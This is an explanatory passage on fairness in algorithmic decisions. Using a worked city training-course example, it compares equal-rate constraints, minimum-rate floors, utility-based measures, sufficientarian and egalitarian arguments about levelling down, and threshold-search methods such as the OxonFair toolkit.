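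Zafar and colleagues tested both criteria on simulated data. Without any fairness constraint, their classifier accepted 16% of one group and 85% of the other, with an accuracy of 87%. Under preferred treatment, the acceptance rates were 20% and 84%, and accuracy did not fall. Requiring equal rates reduced accuracy to 57%, and preferred impact reduced it to 76%. But the equal-rate classifier had to use a single rule for both groups, while the others could use a separate rule for each, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the accuracy loss came from requiring equal rates.

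Despite their names, neither criterion accounts for differences in demand. Zafar and colleagues measure a group's preference by counting positive decisions, so a higher count is always treated as better. If only 400 people in B wanted a place, preferred impact would still require the city to fill 450. Zafar and colleagues acknowledge that some members may not share the preference assumed for their group, and leave individual preferences to future work. Preferred impact does prevent levelling down below the equal-rate policy. *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) extends the preference-based approach to cases where the developer has no data on who belongs to which group.

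### Valuing decisions by their effects

A utility matrix accounts for differences in benefit by giving a value to each combination of decision and true outcome. For example, among people who want a place, finishing the course might be worth 2 units, and dropping out might be worth -1 unit because they gave up paid work to attend.

| | Would finish | Would not finish |
|---|---|---|
| Gets a place | +2 | −1 |
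| No place | 0 | 0 |

At 60/30, 240 of the 300 people in B with places would finish and 60 would not, so B's total benefit is 240 × 2 − 60 = 420. A's is 480 × 2 − 120 = 840. Suppose the city admits the other 100 people in B who want a place, starting with those most likely to finish. Of the first 50, 25 would finish, which raises B's benefit to 445. Of the last 50, only 10 would finish, and the benefit falls to 425. A 40% floor therefore leaves B better off than at 30% but worse off than at 35%. With these values, a place benefits someone on average only if their chance of finishing is more than one in three.

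Demographic parity corresponds to a matrix with a value of 1 for every place and 0 for every rejection. With that matrix, B's benefit would rise from 300 to 350 to 400. *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* shows that the other standard equal-rate criteria correspond to particular matrices, combined with a choice about whom to count. Once the city has chosen its own values, it can require equal average benefits, set a floor on each group's average benefit, or raise the lowest average as far as possible. *When fairness metrics fail* (2024) adds a one-sided version, in which the protected group counts as disadvantaged only if its average benefit is lower by more than a set amount. Here the averages are 0.84 for A and 0.42 for B, so B would count as disadvantaged with a set amount of 0.4 but not 0.5.

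Blandin and Kash (2023), in *Generalizing Group Fairness in Machine Learning via Utilities*, prefer to count how many people in each group get a good enough result:

P(benefit ≥ τ | group A) = P(benefit ≥ τ | group B)

One reason for choosing this form is that a few extreme values can dominate an average. But the threshold τ can decide which group appears worse off. If τ is 0, everyone who doesn't drop out has a good enough result, which is 88% of group A and 94% of group B. If τ is 2, only people who finish have one, which is 48% of A and 24% of B.

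Their main test used 1,000 German loan records, which came with a cost of 5 for lending to a bad risk and 1 for rejecting a good one. They assumed that applicants bear the same costs as the lender, and counted any result other than a default as good enough. Under standard equal-rate measures, fairer algorithms appeared to cost more, but under this measure they did not. That finding depends heavily on what counts as good enough. With this threshold, a lender that rejected every applicant would score perfectly, because nobody would default.

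Blandin and Kash also show that a fairness measure can track something nobody has reason to want. A common measure for sorting people into clusters rewards an even mix of groups in each cluster. When they applied it to maps of Chicago's 50 electoral wards, they found no good reason why a more evenly mixed ward would be better for its voters. If one group had a slight majority in most wards, even mixing could leave the others with little representation.

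Measuring benefits still leaves a choice between equality and a minimum. Gupta and colleagues studied German loan data with values for both the lender and applicants. With separate rules for each group, the lender could give the worst-off group nearly the highest benefit possible and keep about 98% of its maximum expected profit. Fully equalizing the groups' benefits left the lender with less than 75%.

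### When the assumed values are wrong

Whoever fills in the matrix has to guess at other people's interests. *Protecting the Protected Group* (Ben-Porat, Sandomirskiy and Tennenholtz, 2019) constructs a case where a wrong guess harms the group the regulator wants to help. Two groups have 2,100 people each, and a bank lends to 1,400 in one and 700 in the other. Everyone values a loan equally, but the regulator assumes that a loan benefits only people who repay it, and so requires equal opportunity.

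The bank earns 1 unit from each repaid loan and loses 2 on each default. It already lends to all 700 people in the disadvantaged group who would repay, and to 1,050 of the 1,225 (86%) in the other group who would. To raise the 86% to 100%, it would have to lend to 700 more people, three-quarters of whom would default, at a net cost of 875 units. Turning away 100 good borrowers in the disadvantaged group, which already has half as many loans as the other group, would equalize the rates at 86% and cost only 100 units.

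A floor on the true positive rate would not have caused this harm. A floor of up to 86% would change nothing, and a higher one would make the bank lend more to the group that already had more loans. Neither floor would help the disadvantaged group or take loans away from it.

Ben-Porat and colleagues also proved that if the same group starts out worse off under both the assumed and actual values, equalizing the assumed benefits never makes that group worse off. Their model assumes that borrowers gain from a loan on average, so it doesn't cover cases like the cancer drug. The regulator doesn't need exact values if its errors are small compared with the difference between the groups. For example, at 60/30, B's selection rate is half of A's, so B must be the worse-off group if the true value of a place to each person is within a factor of 1.4 of the assumed value.

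This guarantee doesn't apply when some people don't value a place at all. If only 350 people in B wanted one, the 60/30 policy would serve 86% of them and 75% of the people in A who wanted one, so A would already be behind. An equal-rate constraint on places taken would then lead the city to choose 35/35, which would serve everyone in B who wanted a place but reduce the share served in A to 44%.

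### When low demand results from exclusion

All these remedies are based on the 400 people in B who currently want a place, but unfair treatment may have reduced that number. People might not apply because they expect to be rejected, have never heard of the course, or work during class hours. If 600 people in B would want a place under fair conditions, the city serves 300 of 600, or 50%, rather than 75%. Counting only current demand then makes the groups look equally well served, even though B is 25 points behind.

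*AI Fairness in Practice* (2024) gives the example of a company that has long recruited men from privileged educational backgrounds and so may receive applications mainly from such men. A résumé filter could treat all of these applicants fairly without addressing the main inequity, which is in who applies.

The selection process itself can also discourage people from applying. *The Gatekeeper Effect* (2023) models two candidates deciding whether to apply for a job with a screening test. The candidate whom the test measures more accurately is more willing to apply, and this difference in willingness grows with the difference in accuracy. So if a test is less accurate for B, fewer people in B may apply even if they want the job just as much.

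In *Comparing Fairness Criteria Based on Social Outcome* (2018), the employer's cut-off affects whether people acquire skills in the first place. An applicant trains only if

cost of training < reward × increase in the chance of passing the cut-off

Suppose the reward is worth 100 units and training costs 20. If training raises the chance of passing from 10% to 40%, training is worth 30 units and the applicant trains. If the cut-off for the applicant's group is so high that training raises the chance only from 1% to 6%, training is worth 5 units and the applicant doesn't train. The employer then sees few skilled applicants from that group, partly because of its own cut-off. Both papers are theoretical, so they show that selection rules can reduce applications and skills, but not how often this happens.

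With these arguments, advocates of equal rates can better defend the equal-desire assumption as a claim about what people would want under fair conditions, even if it is false today. If 800 people in B would want a place under fair conditions, as in A, then equal service requires equal selection rates. If only 600 would, serving 75% of them takes 450 places, and the policy that serves both groups equally selects 60% of A and 45% of B. The case for closing the whole gap therefore depends on how much of the difference in demand is due to exclusion.

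But low demand doesn't always indicate injustice. Binns discusses luck egalitarians, who accept inequalities that result from free choices but object to those caused by circumstances. By that standard, the city could accept a lower rate for B if its members simply preferred other courses. The distinction is often hard to apply, however. Binns cites Elizabeth Anderson's objection that people who choose to care for dependants instead of earning a wage may still deserve support. If many people in B don't apply because they look after relatives, not applying is partly a choice, but that is a poor reason to plan a course they can't attend.

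Reserving places also doesn't attract more applicants. If 400 people in B apply and the city sets aside 450 places for them, 50 places will stay empty until it moves the classes, advertises more widely or removes whatever else is keeping people away. Kim and colleagues recognize a related limit of their approach, which takes the available options as given, even though those may suit the majority better.

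### How to measure demand

The simplest ways to measure how much each group wants the outcome are to count applications and accepted offers, or to ask people. Researchers can also infer preferences from behaviour. Kim and colleagues note that established techniques exist for this and that companies such as ad platforms often have a commercial reason to use them well. But they warn that a system may estimate a minority's preferences less accurately than the majority's. Past behaviour also depends on past opportunities. If a platform has rarely shown job ads to mothers, their few clicks on such ads are weak evidence that they don't want jobs.

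Even a well-run survey can leave the served share very uncertain. Suppose the city asks 100 randomly chosen people in B whether they want a place, and 40 say yes. With a margin of error of about 10 points, between 300 and 500 people in the group want one. B's served share at 60/30 could then be anywhere from 60% to 100%, which could put it well below or well above A's 75%.

Errors like these carry over into the policy. *Learning Fair Demand Models* (2026) examines a seller who sets prices for two groups to equalize their demand. One of its methods made the seller's estimates of demand perfectly equal, but true demand differed from the estimates. The constraint still shifted the true gap between the groups in much the same way as the estimated gap, which suggests that imperfect estimates can be useful.

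Researchers usually estimate the value of an outcome, as opposed to the number of people who want it, from expert judgement or existing figures, such as the healthy life years in the drug example and the costs in the German loan data. None of these methods directly measures what people would want under fair conditions. The city could learn more by moving some classes to the evening and counting how many more people in B apply.

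### What each rule does when demand is unknown

If the city has to choose a rule before it knows demand in B, the consequences of a wrong guess depend on which rule it chooses. The table assumes that 800 people in A want a place and that the rules count places taken.

| People in B who want a place | Result with a 40% floor (A/B) | Result with equal rates (A/B) |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 60/40 | 45/45 |
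| 450 | 60/40 | 45/45 |
| 400 | 60/40 | 40/40 |
| 300 | 60/30, a shortfall of 10 points | 30/30 |
| 200 | 60/20, a shortfall of 20 points | 20/20 |

In the last two rows, no policy meets the floor, so the table shows the closest one. If the floor is a hard constraint, the city needs to decide in advance what to do in that case. With a shortfall penalty, the city would keep paying for places that nobody wants, and its staff might press unwilling people to enrol. A floor can also be too low. If 600 people in B want a place, the city meets the 40% floor by serving two-thirds of them, and the rule gives it no reason to serve the rest.

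With equal rates, low demand in B reduces the number of places for A. If only 200 people in B want a place, the city has to take places from 400 people in A, and B gains nothing. The gap is then zero, so an official who looks only at the gap has no reason to ask why so few people in B applied. With a floor, A keeps its 600 places and the official sees a shortfall of 20 points in B, which could be due to exclusion or a lack of interest.

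## Setting the minimum and judging the gaps above it

Now suppose that everyone in both groups wants a place on the course and would gain equally from it, so demand can't explain a difference in rates. At 60/40 both groups have reached the 40% floor, but a person in A is still one and a half times as likely to get a place as a person in B. Whether that gap is a problem is a moral question. Philosophers have mostly debated it for individuals and their lives as a whole, so some of their answers are hard to apply to group rates. If the gap doesn't matter, fairness depends only on whether both groups reach 40%, and the city needs a good reason for choosing that number.

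### Having enough

Sufficientarianism is the view that justice requires everyone to have enough, but doesn't require equal amounts. Harry Frankfurt gave it its best-known form in "Equality as a Moral Ideal" (1987). *Is Harry Frankfurt's 'Doctrine of Sufficiency' Sufficient?* (2016) explains that by "enough" Frankfurt means what a person needs to be reasonably content, which can differ from person to person and doesn't depend on what others have. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his later book, *On Inequality*, Frankfurt was criticizing the belief that equality is valuable for its own sake. He didn't object to policies that reduce inequality.

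*What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* retells one of Frankfurt's examples. Ten people have 40 units of food between them, and each needs five units to survive. If they share the food equally, each gets four units and everyone dies. If eight people get five units each, those eight live. The best rule here is to maximise the number of people who have enough, rather than to share equally.

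Alcantud, Mariotti and Veneziani (2022), in *Sufficientarianism*, treat this head count as the core of the view, and one of their examples shows how harsh it can be. Well-being is measured from 0 to 100, and 50 is enough. The head count favours giving two people 62.5 and 0 over 37.5 and 25, because one person then has enough. Adding up the shortfalls reverses the ranking, since they total 50 in the first case and 37.5 in the second.

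However, measuring shortfalls can favor a split that saves fewer people. If ten people each need five units of food to survive, giving eight enough and two none leaves a total shortfall of 10 units, the same as leaving all ten one unit short. Squaring each shortfall before adding gives 50 for the first split, which saves eight people, and 10 for the second, which saves nobody. Whether to count people or measure shortfalls therefore depends on whether part of the minimum is worth having. Four-fifths of a survival ration won't keep anyone alive, but each extra point in B's selection rate gives ten more people in the group a place, so the city has good reason to measure the shortfall.

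Alcantud and colleagues also report the philosopher Paula Casal's 2007 distinction between two claims that sufficientarians make. The positive claim is that it is desirable to bring people up to the threshold, and the negative claim is that society should not be concerned with how things are distributed above it. The positive claim is widely popular. It underlies Canada's guarantee of basic health care, where people can buy insurance for more, and American debates about whether every school district provides an "adequate" education. The city needs only the positive claim to adopt a floor, but it also needs the negative claim to ignore the 20-point gap that remains at 60/40.

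### The levelling-down objection

The most direct reason to reject the negative claim is that equality is valuable in itself. The best-known objection, from Parfit's *Equality or Priority?* (1995), is that if inequality is bad in itself, removing it must be an improvement in one way, even when the only change is that the better-off lose something. Crisp's *Equality, Priority, and Compassion* (2003) gives an example with two groups. In the first outcome, everyone has a welfare level of 9. In the second, one group has 99 and the other has 100. Anyone who values equality for its own sake must think the first outcome is better in some way. Similarly, Mittelstadt and colleagues point out that a government could equalise access to public housing by abolishing it.

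Few egalitarians would recommend either. Most are pluralists, who value welfare as well as equality and can say that 9 for everyone is more equal but much worse overall. The objection is that 9 for everyone isn't better in any respect.

Larry Temkin, the philosopher who has done most to answer the objection, holds that inequality is bad because it is unfair for some people to do worse than others through no fault of their own. He traces the objection to what he calls the Slogan, the principle that one situation can't be better or worse than another in any respect unless it is better or worse for someone. Cases about future people cast doubt on it. If the present generation uses up natural resources, later people will live worse lives, but they won't be the same people who would otherwise have been born. None of them would have been better off under another policy, yet using up the resources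 still seems wrong. If an outcome can be worse without being worse for anyone, an equal outcome might be better in some respect without being better for anyone.

Crisp agrees that the Slogan fails and replaces it with a narrower principle, the welfarist restriction. It covers only choices that don't affect who will exist. In those choices, a feature that leaves someone undeservedly worse off can't count in an outcome's favour unless someone else gains. Temkin challenges this principle too in *Egalitarianism Defended* (2003).

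Neither side has a decisive argument. Someone who thinks undeserved inequality is unfair has no reason to accept the restriction, since it rules out that view from the start. The word "undeservedly" also exempts desert, so Crisp leaves open that it may be in one way good for a wrongdoer to fare worse even if nobody benefits. He would need to explain why fairness can't work the same way. His other argument is that the belief in relative fairness may have grown out of envy, but he offers this as a hypothesis and accepts that the belief may be sound whatever its origin.

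The city can reject a cut from 60/40 to 40/40 without settling the dispute, because a pluralist egalitarian can reject it as firmly as a sufficientarian. An equal-rate constraint doesn't fit the pluralist's position, since it forbids 60/40 whatever its advantages. A gap penalty comes closer because its weight sets how much a gap matters compared with everything else. But the decision-maker's loss covers only the city's own results, so the 200 people in A who would lose places count only as candidates the city would have liked to train. A pluralist who cares about those people for their own sake would have to add their losses to the objective.

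### Why concern might stop at a threshold

A person can reject the negative claim without valuing equality. Parfit's lecture begins with a case from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, in which a parent has one healthy child and one with a painful disability. The family can move to a city, where the disabled child would get special treatment, or to a suburb, where the healthy child would flourish. The healthy child would gain much more from the suburb than the other would from the city. A parent who chooses the city may want to make the children more equal, or may simply believe that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. This is the priority view. It gives no reason to make the healthy child worse off unless that helps the other, so the levelling-down objection does not apply to it. For the training course, it would support more places for B even above 40%, but less strongly as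 B became better off.

Crisp argues that this extra concern has to stop at some level. Suppose raising someone from level 1 to level 2 is worth 100, and each further step is worth one less. Relieving ten people's pain, which raises each from level 1 to level 51, is then worth 37,750. Giving 15,000 people at level 98 a very good chocolate, which raises each by one level, is worth 45,000. So the priority view can favour chocolates for the well-off over pain relief for the badly off if there are enough chocolates.

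Giving less weight to large numbers of well-off people avoids this result but leads to another. In Crisp's Beverly Hills case, someone can offer fine wine to ten rich people or to 10,000 people who are richer still. A rule that discounts numbers heavily enough may favour the ten because they are worse off. Crisp finds this absurd and concludes that, above some level, being worse off than others gives nobody a stronger claim. He sets that level at the point where an imagined impartial spectator would stop feeling compassion. People below it get absolute priority, with greater concern for those who are worse off, and people above it get no special priority.

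The Beverly Hills case is persuasive because everyone in it is thriving. Reaching 40% on one training course doesn't show that people in group B are doing well overall. Many of them may be poor, and a lower chance of training may come on top of worse schools and lower pay. Crisp's threshold applies to how well a person's life goes, so his argument gives the city a reason to ignore the remaining gap only if the lives of people in B are going well enough.

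The negative claim also gives the city no guidance on which group above the floor should give up places when one has to. Kuppler, Kern and colleagues (2021), in *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making*, ask whether people just above the threshold should contribute as much to those below it as people far above it. Suppose a third group of 1,000, C, is at 45%, and the city must take 50 places from another group to help B. It could take them all from A, which would fall to 55%, or all from C, which would fall to 40%. Neither group would have a shortfall, so the floor gives no reason to prefer one option to the other. Most people would probably think A should give up the places, and to that extent they care about a difference above the floor.

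### When the gap itself does harm

The objection to levelling down assumes that a loss for A brings no gain for B. This is false for goods whose value depends on how many other people have them. Suppose local employers have 360 jobs for people who finish the course and choose among those people at random.

| People in A who finish | People in B who finish | Chance of a job for each | Jobs for A | Jobs for B |
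|---|---|---|---|---|
| 480 | 240 | 50% | 240 | 120 |
| 600 | 240 | 43% | 257 | 103 |
| 240 | 240 | 75% | 180 | 180 |

If the city admits everyone in A who would finish, 17 people in B lose a job. If it halves the number of finishers in A, 60 people in B gain one, so cutting A's places isn't levelling down in this case. A floor on B's selection rate would not account for either effect, because that rate is 30% in every row.

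The city could set a floor on jobs instead. With 360 jobs for 2,000 people, the highest floor that both groups can meet is 18%, which makes their rates equal. A floor of 10% would allow A to have 26% of its members in these jobs and B only 10%. When the total number of jobs is fixed, any floor below the equal rate lets one group keep an advantage at the other's expense.

Admission to a ranked school gives a pupil both the school's teaching and its rank. For the teaching, it is reasonable to aim for a minimum that is good enough for each group, because a pupil who learns to read well benefits even if every other pupil does too. For the rank, the aim should be much closer to equal chances, because only some pupils can attend the top-ranked school, and much of its value to them is the advantage it gives them over the others when they apply for universities and jobs.

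Mittelstadt and colleagues, who otherwise argue against levelling down, accept it for some scarce or rivalrous goods (those that one person uses up at another's expense). In American college sport, for example, prestigious men's programmes have received far more money than women's. Most colleges couldn't afford to fund every programme at that level, so a fair baseline may require cutting funding for the men's programmes. They contrast this with cancer screening, where finding fewer cancers in men doesn't help find more in women.

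A gap can also do harm by marking one group as inferior. Some egalitarians object to unequal treatment on this ground because they care about whether people can live together as equals. On this view, the reason for the gap matters as much as its size. If the city stops at 60/40 because the remaining applicants in B would gain little from the course, people in B may accept the difference. But if it stops because officials think 40% is good enough for people like them, the policy insults people in B even though neither group falls below the minimum.

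But equal treatment can be insulting too. In the early 1970s the US Supreme Court let Jackson, Mississippi, respond to a desegregation order by closing all its public swimming pools. Black and white residents then had equal access, but by closing the pools the city told Black residents that it would rather have no pools than shared ones. Officials in Benton County, Oregon, stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the state settled whether same-sex couples could marry. Gay and lesbian residents understood this as support, because it was temporary and meant to speed up their inclusion. In both cases officials lowered everyone's rate to zero, so you can't tell from the rates alone whether the policy respected the people affected. An advocate of equal standing therefore has reason to object to some gaps above a floor, but no reason to favour equal rates regardless of how they are achieved.

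### Where the number comes from

A minimum can be based on what people need. Kuppler and colleagues cite a list of intermediate needs, including nutritious food, protective housing, appropriate health care and education, that serve two basic needs, physical health and the ability to make one's own decisions. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson sets a higher standard, that everyone should have enough to take part in society as an equal, free from domination. Her standard partly depends on what others have, since people may need more education to take part as equals when everyone around them has a degree.

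Need explains why the floor matters to the people below it, and need doesn't fall because the institution finds it inconvenient. But need is a standard for individuals, and it is hard to turn into a rate for a group. If 350 people in B can't find steady work without training, a floor based on need would be at least 35%. The city could meet that floor, however, by admitting 350 other people who are more likely to finish. A floor based on need should therefore apply to the people in need, like Cotter and colleagues' target of finding 95% of the neediest pupils.

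Where errors can cause serious harm, the institution can work out a safety or service level from how much harm each error does. If missing a cancer does 50 times as much harm as an unnecessary follow-up, a hospital should keep lowering its cut-off until finding one more cancer takes 50 unnecessary follow-ups. The share of cancers it then finds is a reasonable minimum, and anyone who disagrees with it can challenge the 50-to-1 ratio. The ratio varies widely between conditions. Mittelstadt and colleagues note that doctors treat suspected rabies even after a negative test, while breast screening can lead to harmful, unnecessary surgery. They want people to settle the acceptable level of harm through local discussion of each use. Those discussions would also show whether patients weigh the two errors as the hospital does.

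The minimum could also be set at the rate of the best-served group. The institution has shown that it can provide this rate to someone, so it can't easily dismiss it as unrealistic. This minimum also gives people who care about equality what they want without lowering anyone's rate. Mittelstadt and colleagues describe a partial version, which raises the worse-off group only to the rate it would have had under an equal-rate constraint. They say that neither version is obviously right and that mathematical convenience shouldn't decide between them. For the city, the full version sets a minimum of 60% and the partial version sets one of 45%.

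The best-served group's rate may be a bad target, though. If a hospital finds only half of the cancers in its best-served group, matching that rate isn't good enough for any group, and if it operates on that group too often, matching that rate would harm the other groups too. The city also has to decide whether the floor should change with A's rate. If it fixes the floor at 80% of A's original 60%, the floor is 48%, and the best policy gives A 60% and B 48%. If it sets the floor at 80% of A's current rate, the floor is an equal-rate constraint with a ratio as its tolerance, and the city again cuts A's rate, choosing about 51% for A and 41% for B. B then gets about seven points less than with the fixed floor, and A about nine points less.

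Cholewa's *Sufficient Level and Beverly Hills* proposes two thresholds, a fixed, objective one and one that depends on relative fairness. This could suit a city that wants to guarantee a minimum and also respond if the rest of the population pulls ahead. But the second threshold would need protection against cuts to A, such as a rule that it can rise but never fall.

Finally, an institution can set the floor at whatever its capacity allows. With 900 places for 2,000 people, the city could promise every group 45% and keep that promise. But capacity usually results from earlier decisions about money, and a floor based on it can never show that the city is providing too little. In Frankfurt's example, a floor based on capacity would be four units of food each, and everybody would die despite reaching it. Capacity is a better guide to how soon the city can reach a floor than to how high the floor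 should be.

### Whether every threshold is arbitrary

Kuppler and colleagues list arbitrariness among the standard criticisms of sufficientarianism. Crisp quotes a similar doubt from the philosopher Richard Arneson, who couldn't see how anyone could single out one level as enough. For a minimum group rate, the difficulty is explaining why it should be 40% rather than 39% or 41%.

Crisp answers that the point where compassion gives out is a principled place to set the threshold. This makes the kind of threshold less arbitrary but doesn't give a number. He rejects tying the threshold to needs, because a compassionate person would still want to help the poor in a very rich society even after they had met all their needs. He also finds that a fixed level of welfare would give a contented dog priority over humans in pain, since on most theories even a happy dog has less welfare than most people.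 Temkin raised further objections, and Crisp (2003) replied that the spectator's compassion is a modified version of the everyday virtue, so objections based closely on the everyday kind are unlikely to succeed. This protects the theory, but the further the spectator's compassion departs from the everyday kind, the less we can learn from people's actual feelings about where it ends.

Another approach is to derive the threshold from more general principles. Chambers and Ye (2023), in *Haves and Have-Nots*, proved that anyone who accepts a few conditions on how to rank distributions must classify every possible share as enough or not enough, and rank distributions by how many people have enough. The main condition applies when everyone starts with the same share. If changing one person's share then makes society worse, no change to anyone else's share can even partly reverse the harm. Under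 a further condition, separability, whether a change to one person's share is an improvement doesn't depend on what other people have.

These conditions leave only two classes, because a third would lead to a contradiction. Suppose the classes were good, medium and poor. Everyone starts at medium, and then Alice falls to poor, which makes society worse. Moving Bob from medium to good now can't be an improvement. But it would have been an improvement before Alice's loss, so by separability it must still be one.

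So a threshold can follow from principles that don't mention one. But the proof doesn't show where the threshold lies, and it depends on a very demanding condition. Many people would say that a large gain for Bob makes up for at least some of a small loss for Alice, and they have no reason to accept the conclusion.

A more practical reply is that an imprecise floor need not be arbitrary. The city may have no argument for 40% over 41% and still have good arguments against 5% and 95%. It can also calculate the losses, which are 25, 100 and 225 for floors of 35%, 40% and 45%. If the evidence about need supports anything from 35% to 45%, officials can discuss whether raising the floor from 40% to 45% is worth another 125 units of loss. They can then give reasons for both the range and their choice within it.

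How much the exact number matters also depends on the form of the rule. It can matter a great deal under Crisp's principle. With a threshold of 25, Crisp would raise one person from 22 to 24 rather than raise any number of people from 26 to 100. The city's minimum rate constraint is also abrupt, since it forbids a rate of 39.9% and allows 40%. A squared shortfall penalty is very small just below the floor, so a small mistake in setting the floor has little effect. An official who is unsure of the number therefore has a reason to prefer the penalty.

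Advocates of equal rates also have to choose a number, unless they require a gap of exactly zero. A tolerance of five percentage points is no easier to derive from first principles than a floor of 40%. They also have to decide which rate to equalise, which usually makes more difference than a point or two of tolerance.

### When groups may have different floors

A single floor for every group is the natural starting point because it expresses the same minimum concern for everyone. Frankfurt's account of "enough" allows for exceptions, since people with different aims and circumstances may need different amounts. *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* handles such exceptions more exactly by using a "claim differentiator", a feature such as need or merit that justifies treating people differently. It compares groups only among people with the same claim.

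Suppose the city decides that people who have been out of work for over a year have a stronger claim to training, and it sets a minimum rate of 60% for them and 20% for everyone else.

| | Out of work for over a year | Everyone else | Minimum places | Floor for the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 900 | 60 + 180 = 240 | 24% |
| B | 500 | 500 | 300 + 100 = 400 | 40% |

The city applies the same two floors to everyone, but the groups end up with different floors. This is easier to defend than choosing 24% for A and 40% for B directly, because the city can explain the difference by need. It also gives someone in A who has been out of work for two years the same protection as someone in B in the same position.

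Groups may also need different amounts of a resource to get the same benefit. In the Santa Clara example, giving every group the same minimum chance of getting to court would require a higher minimum budget for Vietnamese clients, whose rides cost more. If the minimum applies to the benefit, it can be the same for everyone, and spending will differ as needed.

Other reasons for different floors are much weaker. Basing each group's floor on its past rate would give A a floor of 60% and B a floor of 30%, which protects both from cuts but makes the existing gap part of the standard. A lower floor for a group whose results are harder to predict would excuse the institution from collecting better data about that group. And if people in B have low expectations because they have had few opportunities, Frankfurt's standard of reasonable contentment could justify giving them less. The word "reasonable"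 offers some protection only if someone other than the institution judges what people in B could reasonably be content with.

### When a group average hides its members

*Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* applied the minimum to each group's average benefit. Three of its four authors, Corinna Hertweck, Christoph Heitz and Michele Loi, later objected to this in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* They describe a case in which judging two groups by their averages leads to the wrong conclusion about which group has enough. The table uses invented benefit levels that fit their description, with a threshold of 100.

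| | Most members | Other members | Average | Share above 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 95% at 102 | 5% at 20 | 97.9 | 95% |
| Group 2 | 95% at 98 | 5% at 200 | 103.1 | 5% |

Group 1 fails a test based on averages and group 2 passes it. But if a person needs 100 to survive, 95% of group 2 will die, compared with 5% of group 1. Group 2 passes because a few of its members have far more than they need, but their surplus doesn't help the others.

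The objection applies to floors on amounts, such as average spending, average prediction error or the average benefits from a utility matrix. It doesn't apply to a floor on course places, because each person either has a place or doesn't, so an average of 0.4 places per person in B can only mean that 40% of them have one. A related problem can arise with selection rates when a group contains smaller groups. If half of B lives in the north of the city and half in the south, the city could reach 40% overall by admitting 70% of the northerners and 10% of the southerners.

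Maximin has the same weakness when it uses group averages. If the worst-off people belong to a group with a high average, an institution that raises only the lowest average will overlook them. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi suggest looking at the worst-off 5% of each group instead.

For sufficiency, their alternative is to compare the share of each group above the threshold:

P(benefit > t | group 1) = P(benefit > t | group 2)

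Here t is the level that counts as enough for a person. The groups in the table would fail this test badly, since 95% of one group and 5% of the other have enough. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi also check the whole population, because the shares could be equal at 1%, when almost nobody has enough.

This corrects the mistake about averages but brings an equality test back in. An institution could satisfy it by pushing most of group 1 below the threshold until only 5% of each group had enough. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi recognise the danger and describe a version that combines their test with Mittelstadt and colleagues' minimum:

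P(benefit > t | group) > s, for every group

If s is 90%, more than 90% of each group must have enough. Group 1 passes, group 2 fails, and making group 1 worse off doesn't help group 2 pass. The institution now has to justify both the level that is enough for a person and the share of each group that must reach it.

The combined version also leaves the original disagreement unresolved, but now it concerns the share of each group that has enough. If everyone in one group has enough and 91% of another group does, both groups meet the minimum, but everyone without enough belongs to the same group. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi say that anyone who sees this as a sign of injustice should compare the shares for equality. That concern is harder to dismiss than a preference for equality among the rich of Beverly Hills, because the gap here is between people who have enough and people who don't.

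## Computing a policy under each objective

Once the city has chosen a rate, a floor and a constraint or penalty, it still has to work out who gets an offer. The formula (a − 60)² + (b − 30)² assumed the loss from each change in a rate was already known. In practice the city has a list of people with scores and must calculate the loss from those. Suppose the scores fall into four bands, and the city counts +1 for each person who finishes the course and −1 for each who drops out.

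| Chance of finishing | People in A | People in B | Average value of an offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 300 | 150 | +0.8 |
| 70% | 300 | 150 | +0.4 |
| 40% | 200 | 100 | −0.2 |
| 20% | 200 | 600 | −0.6 |

Only the top two bands are worth admitting for the city's own purposes. They contain 60% of A and 30% of B, so 60/30 is still the preferred policy, with a total value of 540. The loss of any other policy is 540 minus its value. At 60/40, for example, the city makes 100 extra offers at a loss of 0.2 each, or 20 in all.

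### Adjusting a cut-off for each group

The simplest procedure leaves the trained model alone and changes only the cut-offs:

1. Score a set of people whose outcomes and groups the developer knows, and whom the model did not learn from.
2. Sort each group by score and keep a running count of those who would finish and those who wouldn't. The counts give the group's rates at every possible cut-off.
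3. Pair each cut-off for A with each cut-off for B, and calculate the value and the chosen fairness measure for each pair.
4. Discard every dominated pair, meaning one that some other pair matches on both measures and beats on at least one.
5. Among the remaining pairs, known as the Pareto frontier, choose the one with the highest value that satisfies the constraint.

With four bands and the option of admitting nobody, the city has five possible cut-offs for each group, which makes 25 possible pairs. The fairness measure determines which pairs remain after the fourth step.

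| Fairness measure | Surviving policies (A/B), with the loss of each |
|---|---|
| Gap in selection rates | 60/30 (0), 60/40 (20), 30/30 (120) |
| Lowest selection rate | 60/30 (0), 60/40 (20), 60/100 (380), 80/100 (420), 100/100 (540) |

If the city requires equal rates, it has to choose 30/30, which is pure levelling down. If it sets a floor of 40%, it chooses 60/40. The 30/30 policy isn't on the second list because 60/30 has the same lowest rate and a higher value.

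*OxonFair* (Delaney, Fu and colleagues, 2024) presents a free toolkit that automates this search. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, who proposed minimum rate constraints, co-wrote the paper. The user supplies a trained classifier, a validation set and the groups, then names an objective, a measure to constrain and a level. For example, `fit(accuracy, recall.min, 0.8)` searches for the most accurate cut-offs at which every group's true positive rate is at least 80%. To limit a gap between groups instead, the user names a measure of that gap. The toolkit can constrain any measure it can calculate from each group's counts of right and wrong decisions. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists the code under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. When the index last checked, in November 2024, the code had been changed that day.

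The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of groups. With 100 cut-offs per group, two groups give 10,000 combinations and five give 10 billion. The running counts reduce the work, because the toolkit goes through the people only once and then combines totals. In a test by Delaney and colleagues on US census data, searching the cut-offs took 0.04 seconds for two groups, 0.8 seconds for four and 43 seconds for five. A competing training method in the Fairlearn package took between 20 and 47 seconds on the same tasks.

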